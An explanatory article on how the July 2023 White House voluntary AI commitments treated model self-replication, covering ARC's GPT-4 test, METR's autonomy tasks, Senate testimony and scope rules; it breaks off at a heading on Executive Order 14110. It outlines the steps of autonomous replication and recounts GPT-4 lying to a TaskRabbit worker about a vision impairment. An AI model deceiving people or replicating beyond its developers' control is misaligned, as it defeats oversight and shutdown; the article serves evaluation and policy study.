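# Self-replication and autonomy testing in the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

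## How AI self-replication came to be tested by mid-2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The seven were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Michigan Public, 2023), and nine more companies joined over the following year. Under the first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to test their models for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security. The accompanying list of risks, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, ranges from weapons and cyberattacks to bias and includes the capacity of models to make copies of themselves.

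In March 2023, four months before the commitments, OpenAI published the outcome of a test of whether its model GPT-4 could replicate itself. In May, researchers from several of the companies included a closely related ability in a list of dangerous capabilities.

### What a model would have to do

A model here means a very large file of numbers (the weights, which training has adjusted) plus the software that runs it. Self-replication means that the model makes a working copy of itself on another machine. The idea is older than language models. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI traced it back to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that Robert Morris wrote in 1988. Interest in the subject revived because a language model might get through steps that nobody wrote down for it, whereas a worm repeats a routine that its author fixed in advance.

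Researchers often test for something broader than self-replication, called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which a model gains resources, copies itself and adjusts to obstacles without human help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the term to a July 2023 framework from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks in the world without human direction, is broader still. A model that could run a small software project alone for a week would have considerable autonomy, but it might still be unable to copy itself. The commitments mention only self-replication, but much of the relevant testing is described as testing for ARA or autonomy.

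ARA requires several abilities, which testers can examine separately. The model needs money, or something else it can turn into computing power, because large models run on expensive hardware. It also needs its own weights, or another route to a running copy. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model has to defeat the developer's security to get them, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open model. The model then has to get the copy running on the new machine, which is ordinary but fiddly systems work. Finally, it has to keep the copy running as bills come due, software breaks and the server's owner may notice something odd. A model that manages most of these steps but fails at one does not replicate for long, so partial scores are hard to interpret. They can also understate the danger, since a person may supply the missing part.

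The copying step causes the most confusion. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* points out that METR's framework did not require a model to take its own weights out of its developer's control. The paper uses a narrower test, in which the system itself must transfer the model's full weights to a target machine and run there. Neither test is simply a harder version of the other, because a model might pass the narrower one in a laboratory network without earning any money, and an agent might do well on many ARA tasks without accessing its own weights.

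Self-replication is also different from self-improvement. A copy has the same abilities as the original, though two copies can do more work than one. Self-improvement means that a model helps to produce a better model, for example by doing machine-learning research. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, OpenAI put both under the heading of model autonomy but used separate sets of tasks for replication and for the automation of research. Evidence that a model can do one is not evidence that it can do the other, although each could help with the other. For example, a system that improves itself might get better at copying itself.

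### Ability, inclination and two kinds of harm

Red-teaming, the method in the commitments, means deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities, before or after release. The term comes from security work, where a "red team" plays the attacker. OpenAI said in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it used the term loosely, to include stress tests and boundary tests. A capability evaluation is more specific, in that testers give a model a task and record whether it can do it.

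Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, urged developers to test both what a model is capable of and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do of its own accord. A tester who sees a model copy itself when instructed has learned nothing about whether it would try without the instruction. A failure is more informative because, if the testers have drawn out the best the model can do, a model that cannot replicate on request will not replicate on its own initiative either.

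The same distinction explains why self-replication matters for two kinds of harm. One is misuse, where a person causes harm with a model's help. Somebody could instruct a capable model to commit fraud and keep spreading, and the copies might continue after police arrested that person. The other is loss of control, where a model acts, without anyone's instruction, against its developers' or users' intentions in ways that they cannot stop. The ability is the same in both cases, but the source of the intention differs. Shevlane and colleagues drew a practical rule from this, which is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. A developer who follows this rule does not need to decide which is more likely before acting on a test result.

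The case for singling out replication rests mostly on loss of control. A developer can normally monitor the requests that reach its model through an API (the interface that customers' programs use) and can switch off its own servers. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), neither measure works once a model replicates reliably, because the copies run on machines the developer does not own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also argues that copies that hide better, earn more money or resist interference will outlast the others, so the population drifts towards those hardest to remove. METR gave a similar reason for its choice of subject on an earlier version of its home page, where it said it saw no clear upper limit to the damage if harmful systems could replicate and resist shutdown.

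The argument depends heavily on the word "reliably", because it describes what would follow from a robust ability to self-replicate. Copies that crash or run out of money within days would have little chance to evolve. Cloud companies can also close accounts and banks can freeze payments, so the developer is not the only party able to act. No experiment in 2023 came close to testing for a robust ability, and those that took place tested only whether current models had the component skills at all.

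### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates, it engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, in fields from fairness to nuclear risk. It gave ARC, one of these outside testers, early access to assess "power-seeking", meaning a tendency to accumulate power and resources. OpenAI's reasoning, set out in the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, was that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown. A capable system might therefore pursue resources and survival even if nobody had made them its goals. This concern is about a model's tendencies, but ARC tested an ability, namely whether GPT-4 could replicate and acquire resources on its own.

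A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that repeatedly executed the commands in the model's output and returned the results to it. This let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether such a program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model's API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and become more robust.

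A "copy" in this arrangement would have been a second instance of the program, calling a model through the same kind of account. GPT-4's weights would have stayed on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could have stopped copies that relied on GPT-4 by closing the account. The test examined a model's general resourcefulness much more than its ability to escape with its own weights.

OpenAI listed some of the tasks:

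- a phishing attack (a deceptive message meant to extract information or access) on a particular person
- the installation of an open-source language model on a new server
- sensible high-level plans, including the identification of weak points in the model's own situation
- the concealment of its traces on the server it was using
- the hiring of people for simple jobs through services such as TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs

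The server task was a proxy for running a copy of the model, and the hiring task was a proxy for getting past obstacles that software alone cannot clear. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. OpenAI's summary was slightly more cautious, describing the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources autonomously and the risk itself as speculative. The summary gave no success rates for the separate tasks, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4 failed narrowly or by a wide margin.

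OpenAI disclosed the limits of ARC's tests. ARC had several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released one, which could handle longer texts and, in some cases, solved problems better. OpenAI said that shortcomings in both areas had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the kind of task being tested), which might have improved its performance. OpenAI said that a reliable judgement of the released model would require experiments on the final version, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before these were done. The finding was therefore a preliminary negative result about weaker versions, and it supports only modest confidence about the released model.

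In a famous episode from the test, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on ARC's fuller account, a human suggested and facilitated much of what happened, although the episode is often retold as if the model had thought of hiring a human and carried out the plan itself. OpenAI had itself cautioned that the examples in the system card were cherry-picked. The episode is weak evidence of autonomy, but it is still of some interest because the model told a stranger a plausible lie in order to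 complete a task.

### Self-proliferation on a list of nine

In May 2023, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" included self-replication in a general scheme for testing AI models. The paper, by Shevlane and 20 others, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano of ARC, reported no new experiments. It argued that developers should extend their existing tests, which mostly measured properties such as bias and truthfulness, to cover extreme risks. As a guide, it described these as risks of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

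The paper's table of dangerous capabilities has nine entries: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test) and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation is the counterpart of self-replication but is described much more broadly. It covers breaking out of the local environment, exploiting gaps in the systems that monitor a model, earning revenue, buying cloud computing with the proceeds and operating a large number of other AI systems, which need not be copies of the model. The description ends with exfiltrating the model's own code and weights. Building new AI systems and adapting existing ones fall under "AI development", so replication and improvement are separate categories here too.

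The paper expected the riskiest situations to combine several of the listed capabilities. Replication is an example, because a model that had to earn money, get past security and avoid notice would draw on planning, deception and cyber skills at once. The paper also noted that users could supply some capabilities and that a model could outsource others to people such as crowdworkers. The CAPTCHA episode is a small example of such outsourcing. Testing only what a model can do alone may therefore miss some of what it could do with people's help.

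The paper recommended that a worrying result for any of these capabilities lead a developer to delay or pause training, and that it inform decisions about release, security and what to report to outsiders. It called for developers to run evaluations themselves and for outside researchers and independent auditors to have access, though it acknowledged that there were few such auditors. It also acknowledged that tests before release could not anticipate everything a model would do in a complex setting afterwards. The paper gave developers a reason to test for replication and a way to use the results, but it did not specify how well a model would have to perform before the result counted as worrying.

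### Twelve tasks for four agents

ARC's evaluations team published its own account of this work only after the White House announcement, in a post by Beth Barnes that GreaterWrong's *METR (org)* index dates to 1 August 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the report by Kinniment and colleagues, defined ARA. The team described the work as a pilot for the evaluations that larger models would need. A research-paper version followed in December.

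The researchers built four simple agents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Each combined a language model with a controlling program, much as in the earlier test. The program gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the kinds of action it could take. The model then chose an action, received the result and chose again. A human overseer watched and could intervene, a sensible precaution because the agents had access to real services.

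The team set these agents 12 tasks relevant to ARA. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* identifies three as related to the copying process. One was to set up GPT-J, an older open-source model, on a rented server. Another, far harder, was to write a program that would use a language model to spread across poorly protected machines. The other nine tasks concerned related skills more than replication itself.

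The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that the evaluations could not rule out that near-future agents would be. They thought further training of existing models might produce much more competent agents, even if that training was not aimed at replication. They recommended testing the next generation of models both during and after training.

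Both sets of results describe models from early 2023 under simple controlling programs, and tests since late 2024 have superseded them. Their lasting contribution was the method of breaking replication into tasks, letting an agent attempt them with real tools, and reporting how far it gets.

### From the May meeting to the July announcement

The White House began to press the companies in person on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House readout (2023) lists three topics: transparency about AI systems, the ability to evaluate and verify their safety, and security against malicious actors. Self-replication does not appear in it. President Biden stopped by and, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, asked the executives to "educate us" about what was most needed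 to protect society. At about the same time, the administration announced that leading developers would take part in a public evaluation of their models, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*.

Twelve days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the subject before a Senate subcommittee, where Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus also testified (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale, and safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities. As an example, he gave a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) took this as a hint at "futuristic concerns". Altman said OpenAI had used the example in the past, which is consistent with ARC's test of GPT-4,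 and offered to send the senators a longer list.

By June, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients's office was preparing federal actions on AI. An official told reporters that senior staff met on AI two or three times a week and were trying to secure commitments from leading companies (The Hill, *Biden meets with AI experts on managing risks*, 2023). MeriTalk quoted the same announcement on the reason for the hurry, "we don't want to solve yesterday's problem." Fortune (2023) reported that Biden was also meeting critics of the technology industry in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League.

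Between May and July the group grew from four companies to seven as Amazon, Meta and Inflection joined. The administration also consulted other governments, including those of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Accounts of who drafted the commitments are brief. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), described the safeguards as "brokered" by the administration. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, gave slightly more detail in a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He said officials called the executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, then "worked with them on those commitments", and the companies came back in July. His account describes joint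 drafting but does not specify who contributed which line.

There is no public evidence of who proposed the item on self-replication. The circumstances suggest the companies, and OpenAI in particular, but only weakly. OpenAI had arranged the GPT-4 test, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had cited self-replication to the Senate as the model example of a safety test, and Biden had asked the executives for this sort of advice. Altman and the commitments also both used "self-replicate", while Shevlane and colleagues wrote "self-proliferation". But the word is an ordinary one, Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff helped write the paper, and any official who had read the GPT-4 system card could have suggested the item without a company's help.

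Contemporary reactions do not explain why self-replication was included. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* welcomed the promise to red-team for dangerous capabilities and listed self-replication alongside biological and cyber risks, but did not mention its origin. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, identified cybersecurity and biosecurity as the priorities and did not discuss self-replication.

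## What the July 2023 commitments asked for

Self-replication appears once in the text that the White House published on 21 July 2023. The document is a few pages long and contains a preamble, a rule on scope and eight numbered commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The fourth of five bullet points under the first commitment reads, in full, "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". Because the bullet point is not a complete sentence, what companies agreed to depends on the surrounding text.

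Sixteen companies signed in three rounds. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the first seven already included most of the developers able to build frontier models, the most capable of the day. On the eve of the announcement, a White House official told reporters that other companies were welcome to join, according to Michigan Public. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives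 Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The companies that signed in September were a more mixed group. Cohere trained large language models, but Nvidia mainly sold chips, Adobe sold design software and Scale AI supplied training data. The September group signed a revised text, so the commitments exist in two versions. The line on self-replication is identical in both, but some of the wording that governs it differs.

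### The first commitment, clause by clause

In the title of commitment 1, companies promise internal and external red-teaming of their AI in areas including misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, with biology, cyber and "other safety areas" as examples. Self-replication is not named in the title, so it has to fall under misuse, national security or the loose phrase "other safety areas".

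The paragraph beneath the title gives three reasons for red-teaming: successful products, public confidence and protection against "significant national security threats". It does not list keeping models under human control as a reason. The companies then acknowledge that evaluation is "an open area of scientific inquiry" and promise to advance it. That description was accurate for self-replication, since ARC's work on GPT-4 and Claude was still at the pilot stage.

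Each company's central promise is to develop a red-teaming regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope", with help from independent experts in the relevant fields. In designing the regime, the company will give "significant attention" to the subjects in the five bullets. Below the bullets, the companies promise research on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and on making systems more robust against misuse. They also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures to the public.

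### Self-replication beside the other four subjects

The five bullets look like a uniform list, but they differ in how much they give a tester to work with.

| Subject | What testers should examine | How harm would arise, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological | Risks | Systems lower the barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons |
| Cyber | Capabilities | Systems help to find and exploit vulnerabilities, or to use them in operations |
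| System interaction and tool use | Effects, including the capacity to control physical systems | Not stated |
| Self-replication | The capacity of models to copy themselves | Not stated |
| Societal | Risks | Bias and discrimination, as examples |

The weapons bullet covers the risk that a model lets someone build or obtain a weapon who otherwise could not. Testers can measure this by comparing how far people get with the model and without it, and Anthropic had already begun to study that question. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023), by the company's chief executive, describes a six-month study with biosecurity experts on the steps in producing biological weapons that require specialised expertise. The models of the day could supply some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably".

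The word "aid" in the cyber bullet also implies a human attacker. The bullet has a caveat that the same abilities can help defenders and might belong in a product. A developer can therefore release a model it has found to have strong cyber skills and still keep the commitment.

The bullet on self-replication includes no route to harm and no caveat. It doesn't specify who would start the copying, what the copies would do afterwards, or how good a model would have to be at it before anyone should worry. It also leaves unclear what counts as a copy, so very different tests fit the wording. In ARC's test of GPT-4, a "copy" would have been a second program calling the same remote model. A much narrower test would require a system to move its own weights to another machine and run there. Another would give a model full access to its own files and ask it to duplicate them, which takes very little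 skill. Two companies could therefore run different tests and truthfully report opposite results.

"Self-replicate" is the only term in the list that the drafters put in quotation marks. This suggests that they thought the word was unfamiliar, yet they defined it only as making copies. They also wrote "models" here but "systems" in the weapons and cyber bullets. Developers often use "system" to mean a model together with the software around it, and a language model cannot copy anything without that software. It would be unreasonable to read the bullet as excluding agents for that reason, especially as the title covers "models or systems", but the choice of word does suggest that nobody worked through what a test would involve.

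Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, saw a similar problem in the commitments as a whole. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, four days after the announcement, alongside Amodei and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said the signatories probably had different ideas of what made a system dangerous and that the government should supply a definition. He was discussing the release of open models, but the point applies more strongly to self-replication, because the companies had not even agreed on a term for it.

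Neither version of the commitments uses the word "autonomy" or "autonomous". The bullet on system interaction and tool use comes closest, since a model that carries out long tasks by itself has to use tools. A company could test for autonomy under that heading, but it could also satisfy the heading by checking whether a chatbot handles a calendar or a search engine safely. The example in the text, control of physical systems, suggests robots or industrial equipment more than a program renting servers. Among the parts of autonomous replication and adaptation, copying has its own bullet, acquiring resources fits at best under tool use, and overcoming obstacles without help has no obvious place.

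The White House's summaries omitted the companies' promise about self-replication. In the preamble to the July text, the companies' duty of safety involves assessing "biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks". The July fact sheet, which CNAS reproduced with comments from its researchers, describes the testing in terms of biosecurity, cybersecurity and broader societal effects, and the September fact sheet repeats this almost word for word.

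The omission affected how specialists discussed the commitments. Michael Depp of CNAS wrote that the items on the fact sheet's list were "not primarily AI problems" but existing problems to which AI was being added, so earlier work in each field would help. That is a fair description of bioweapons, hacking and discrimination, but it fits self-replication badly, because testers had hardly any earlier work to use apart from research on computer worms.

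### What a company had to do

A company that signed had to design a red-teaming regime that gave significant attention to self-replication, but it did not strictly have to run a test. If its safety staff spent a week on the subject and concluded that their next model was far too weak to copy itself, the company could reasonably claim to have kept the promise. The promise also did not require a company to act on any test result. A company could set its model a long series of realistic tasks, watch it succeed at all of them, and release it anyway without breaking the promise.

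In his opening remarks, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, commended the president for acting but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He said that on the most serious issues companies had only undertaken to give attention to the problem. Anna Makanju, a vice president at OpenAI, had described the same commitments as "specific and concrete practices". She was right about some of them. An outsider can look for a bounty for people who report flaws, or a watermark on generated images, but can't check whether a company has given a problem significant attention.

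Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments also did not specify how red-teaming results should affect release decisions. They asked whether senior staff would have to see the results before approving a model, and whether outside experts would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that might still change. Testing an earlier version had been a weakness of the GPT-4 test, in which ARC never had the released model, and nothing in the commitments would have prevented this from happening again.

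Russell proposed a stricter rule at the hearing. He wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers, and compulsory recall of systems that violated the rules. Unlike his proposal, the commitments don't specify what would trigger action or what the consequence would be. But his rule would have been hard to apply, because someone would have to notice the copying or break-in, and a switch under the developer's control might not reach copies on other people's machines. Testing for these capacities before release comes early enough to be useful, provided that somebody acts on the results.

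The promise also applied only to "public releases". Amodei told senators that testing should take place at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could deal with dangerous abilities before going further. The commitments did not include this, and they did not cover models that a company used only internally. Waiting until release to test a model does little harm if the concern is what customers might do with it, but that may be late if the concern is the model acting by itself, because by then it has been running on the developer's own computers for months.

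The commitments also left open how good the testing had to be. The companies promised to draw on independent experts. For biology they could hire from an established profession, but they had hardly anyone to hire for self-replication. In his written testimony, Amodei named only ARC as an example of the nonprofits trying to develop tests of whether systems could escape control. Standards varied even in biology. Blumenthal recalled Amodei telling him that another company had used graduate students for the same task that Anthropic gave to leading biosecurity specialists. Amodei declined to criticise other companies and said the required expertise should be very high, but he thought it more important that the rules could change when a test that had seemed sound turned out not to be.

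Several of the other commitments bear on self-replication indirectly:

- Under commitment 2, companies would work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" with one another and with governments. A model that began to show some ability to copy itself would fall under this.
- Commitment 3 required them to protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff. The measures, such as a secure environment and limited access, would also make it harder for a model to take its own weights, though the text treats the weights mainly as valuable intellectual property.
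- Commitment 6 dealt with public reports.

The reports matter most for anyone who wants to check what a company did. Under commitment 6, each signatory would publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The reports should include "the safety evaluations conducted", including those for dangerous capabilities, to the extent that it was responsible to disclose them. This exception is sensible because a detailed account of how a model got past a security measure could help an attacker. But if a report doesn't mention self-replication, a reader cannot tell whether the company ran no test or ran one and withheld the results.

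Commitment 1 partly closes this gap. Its promise to disclose red-teaming procedures has no exception for sensitive material, so a company that took both commitments seriously would at least say whether it tested for self-replication, even if it withheld the results. This is probably the text's firmest requirement on the subject, but an outsider has to combine two clauses to find it.

The commitments gave no one the job of checking that companies kept them. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), reported that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't identify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, raised the same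 objection and called for enforceable rules. Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove they had met them. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the companies wanted to help write the test by which others would grade them. They had little competition in writing tests for self-replication, because few people outside the industry knew how to do it.

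### Which models fell within scope

The July text limited the commitments on particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as part of that frontier. The companies therefore did not promise to test the models they were already selling. As Fist pointed out, they also promised nothing about future models that only equalled GPT-4, or about specialised systems without its breadth.

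"Current" could mean as of July 2023, which would permanently include any later model stronger than GPT-4, or as of each new model's release, which would include a model only if it was more powerful than everything then available. The list of named models suggests the first reading but does not establish it. The commitments also do not specify how to judge whether one model is "overall" more powerful than another that is better at some things and worse at others.

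The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the September signatories, covered models more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", whereas the July text had used the industry frontier as the threshold. The change made sense for the newcomers, most of whom had no prospect of overtaking GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised almost nothing. Neither the September text nor the fact sheet indicates that the new wording replaced the old for the first seven companies, so they presumably remained under the July rule.

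The table shows how much the choice of rule matters by applying each rule to four later models, regardless of which version each developer had signed. The comparisons are based on the developers' own claims and the common benchmarks of the time.

| Model | Stronger than the frontier of July 2023? | Stronger than everything available at its release? | Stronger than the company's previous best? |
|---|---|---|---|
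| Inflection-2 (Inflection, November 2023) | No | No | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, March 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Granite 3.0 (IBM, October 2024) | No | No | Yes |

The commitments cover Claude 3 Opus on any reading, because Anthropic reported better scores than GPT-4's on most standard tests. Llama 3.1 405B was clearly stronger than the original GPT-4, but Meta presented it as a rival to the best models of mid-2024 without claiming a general lead over them, so Meta's obligation depends on the meaning of "current". The July rule that Inflection had signed did not cover Inflection-2, because Inflection described the model as second only to GPT-4. Oddly, the September rule that IBM had signed did cover IBM's Granite 3.0 models if they improved on its earlier ones, even though they were small and much weaker than Inflection-2's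 larger rivals.

The September version covered more models but committed companies to less for each one. Companies give significant attention to the five subjects "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new sentence in the introduction says, in effect, that different companies have different responsibilities and that the priority of each risk depends on the system. IBM could therefore fairly decide that self-replication was not relevant to a small model built for business use. But a company can judge relevance to a model's capabilities only if it has some idea what they are, and the purpose of the test is to find out.

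Both scope rules depend on a model's overall power, which is a poor guide to the risk from self-replication. Meta released Llama 2 in the same week as the commitments and made its weights free to download, so copying the model would not require stealing them. Llama 2 fell outside the July rule because it was weaker than GPT-4 and already on the market. Paul Scharre of CNAS objected to the fact sheet's line that companies would release weights only when they intended to and after considering the security risks. He called this "a gaping hole" and noted that a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards had appeared online within a day.

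The commitments also applied only to releases of new models, so they did not require anyone to test an older model combined with new software. By the summer of 2023, hobbyists were using AutoGPT, a program that turned existing chatbots into agents that could take actions on the internet. Blumenthal asked about it at the hearing, and Amodei replied that such agents were not yet very effective but gave "a taste of the future". A much better program of this kind might give an old model new abilities, including some relevant to self-replication.

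The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. They set no end date and no procedure for leaving. The clause does not specify whose regulations would count, or whether a law on cyber testing alone would release companies from the part about self-replication. In 2023 the administration expected the wait to be short. The July preamble called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the September fact sheet described them as a bridge to government action.

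### Misuse or loss of control

People who followed the debate in 2023 could read the self-replication line either as official recognition that developers might lose control of their models or as one more item on a security list written with criminals and hostile states in mind.

The loss-of-control reading rests on these premises:

1. Researchers had begun to test for replication mainly because a developer could not switch off copies on other people's machines.
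2. The bullet describes something a model does to itself. Unlike the weapons and cyber bullets, it does not imply a person whom the model helps.
3. The White House published the text and the president announced it.

If all three premises hold, a worry that had belonged to a small research community became part of a presidential initiative. The first premise is sound, but it concerns the history of the idea. Whoever drafted the bullet may have had other reasons, and there is no record of them. The second describes the wording accurately but is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bullet would still apply if a criminal told a model to copy itself. On the third, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes Biden at the announcement on the companies' "fundamental obligation" to make safe products. Still, the commitments had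 no legal force, unlike Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed that October.

The misuse reading starts from the rest of the document:

1. The title sets out the areas for testing as misuse, societal risks and national security.
2. The bullets fill in those areas, so self-replication must belong to one of them.
3. Nowhere does the text describe a model that resists or evades the people in charge of it.
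4. A reader has to interpret an undefined item by what surrounds it.

It follows that the commitments treated self-replication only as a national-security concern. The second premise is the weak one, because the title introduces its areas with "including" and ends with "other safety areas", which leaves the list open. Tool use also does not fit neatly into the named areas. The third premise is nearly right. The promised interpretability research is a partial exception, since understanding a system's "decision-making processes" would help to detect aims that its developers had not intended. But the accompanying research promise concerns robustness "against misuse", and the protection of weights is aimed at people who might steal or leak them.

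Whether a company is worried about misuse or loss of control affects how it should design the test and respond to a positive result. The distinction matters little after a well-run test with a negative result, because a model that fails the test is unlikely to pose either danger. To test for misuse, the company should let a skilled person help the model with difficult steps, as a criminal would, whereas testing for loss of control requires seeing how far the model gets without help. The remedies also differ. A company can train a model to refuse criminals and can close their accounts, but neither measure does much about a model that acts on its own inside the company. That requires limits on what the model can access and close monitoring of its work.

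The commitments do specify the timing of red-teaming, tying it to public release, when outsiders gain access, and requiring none earlier. This timing suits a concern with misuse but leaves much of the loss-of-control problem unaddressed.

Amodei's testimony that week suggests how one signatory understood the commitments. In his written list of what a testing regime should include, he said misuse of biology, cyber systems and radiological materials "should have top priority" because the threat was severe and near. Further down the list, he wrote that tests "could measure the capacity for autonomous systems to escape control" as a start on the risks of future systems. He then said that the White House commitments obliged companies to do "this type of testing" and that legislation could make it mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive therefore included loss of control in the same broad programme,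 but as an optional addition. He told senators that the risk from truly autonomous models was more than two or three years away, though perhaps not much more. He also wrote that such distant risks were hard to address through policy, and that it might be best to deal with more imminent ones first, as practice.

The misuse reading therefore describes the document better, but the loss-of-control reading better explains why the bullet was included. The bullet lists self-replication as an ability to test for, without the reasoning that had made people want to test for it. A company already concerned about loss of control could use the bullet as a reason to test thoroughly, but the text gives other companies no argument for sharing that concern. Blumenthal mentioned at the hearing that Anthropic and OpenAI had both already considered self-replication in their red-teaming, so for them the commitment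 described existing practice.

### Was the risk worth including?

Supporters and critics of the commitments disagreed over whether self-replication belonged in them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, supported the commitments, including self-replication, and hoped "binding and detailed commitments" would follow. Blumenthal was less sure how self-replication sounded, and told the hearing that the "science fiction image" of an out-of-control, self-replicating machine held his constituents' attention. He thought these fears needed an answer and asked whether Congress should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a means of shutting a system down. Amodei agreed that this made sense, since some systems would pass tests and later prove unsafe.

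Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the self-replication line should not have been included. She told Tech Brew that the bullets on tool use and self-replication did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". In her view, they reflected a belief that language models were a step towards artificial general intelligence, which would become sentient or autonomous and take over. She called this a "weird fantasy world". She evidently took the self-replication bullet to be about loss of control.

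The evidence published at the time gave her some support, because ARC had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating. But testing for an ability is a way to find out whether the fear has any basis. It does not assume that the ability exists or that the model is sentient, and it costs little compared with training the model. Her argument is stronger as one about priorities. Companies have limited safety staff, so work on replication leaves less time for work on discrimination, which was already affecting people. The commitments offered no guidance on that trade-off, since they asked for the same "significant attention" to all five subjects.

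Bender also suggested that Nvidia and IBM might have been absent in July partly because they did not engage in such talk. Both companies signed seven weeks later, to a text that kept the line on self-replication but added "where relevant" before it.

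## Self-replication in federal policy, October 2023 to January 2025

Self-replication first appeared in a document with legal force on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the commitments, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, the reports had to include the results of any tests on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". One later federal document repeated the phrase, and the others referred to autonomy more generally or left the subject out.

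### Which models the order covered

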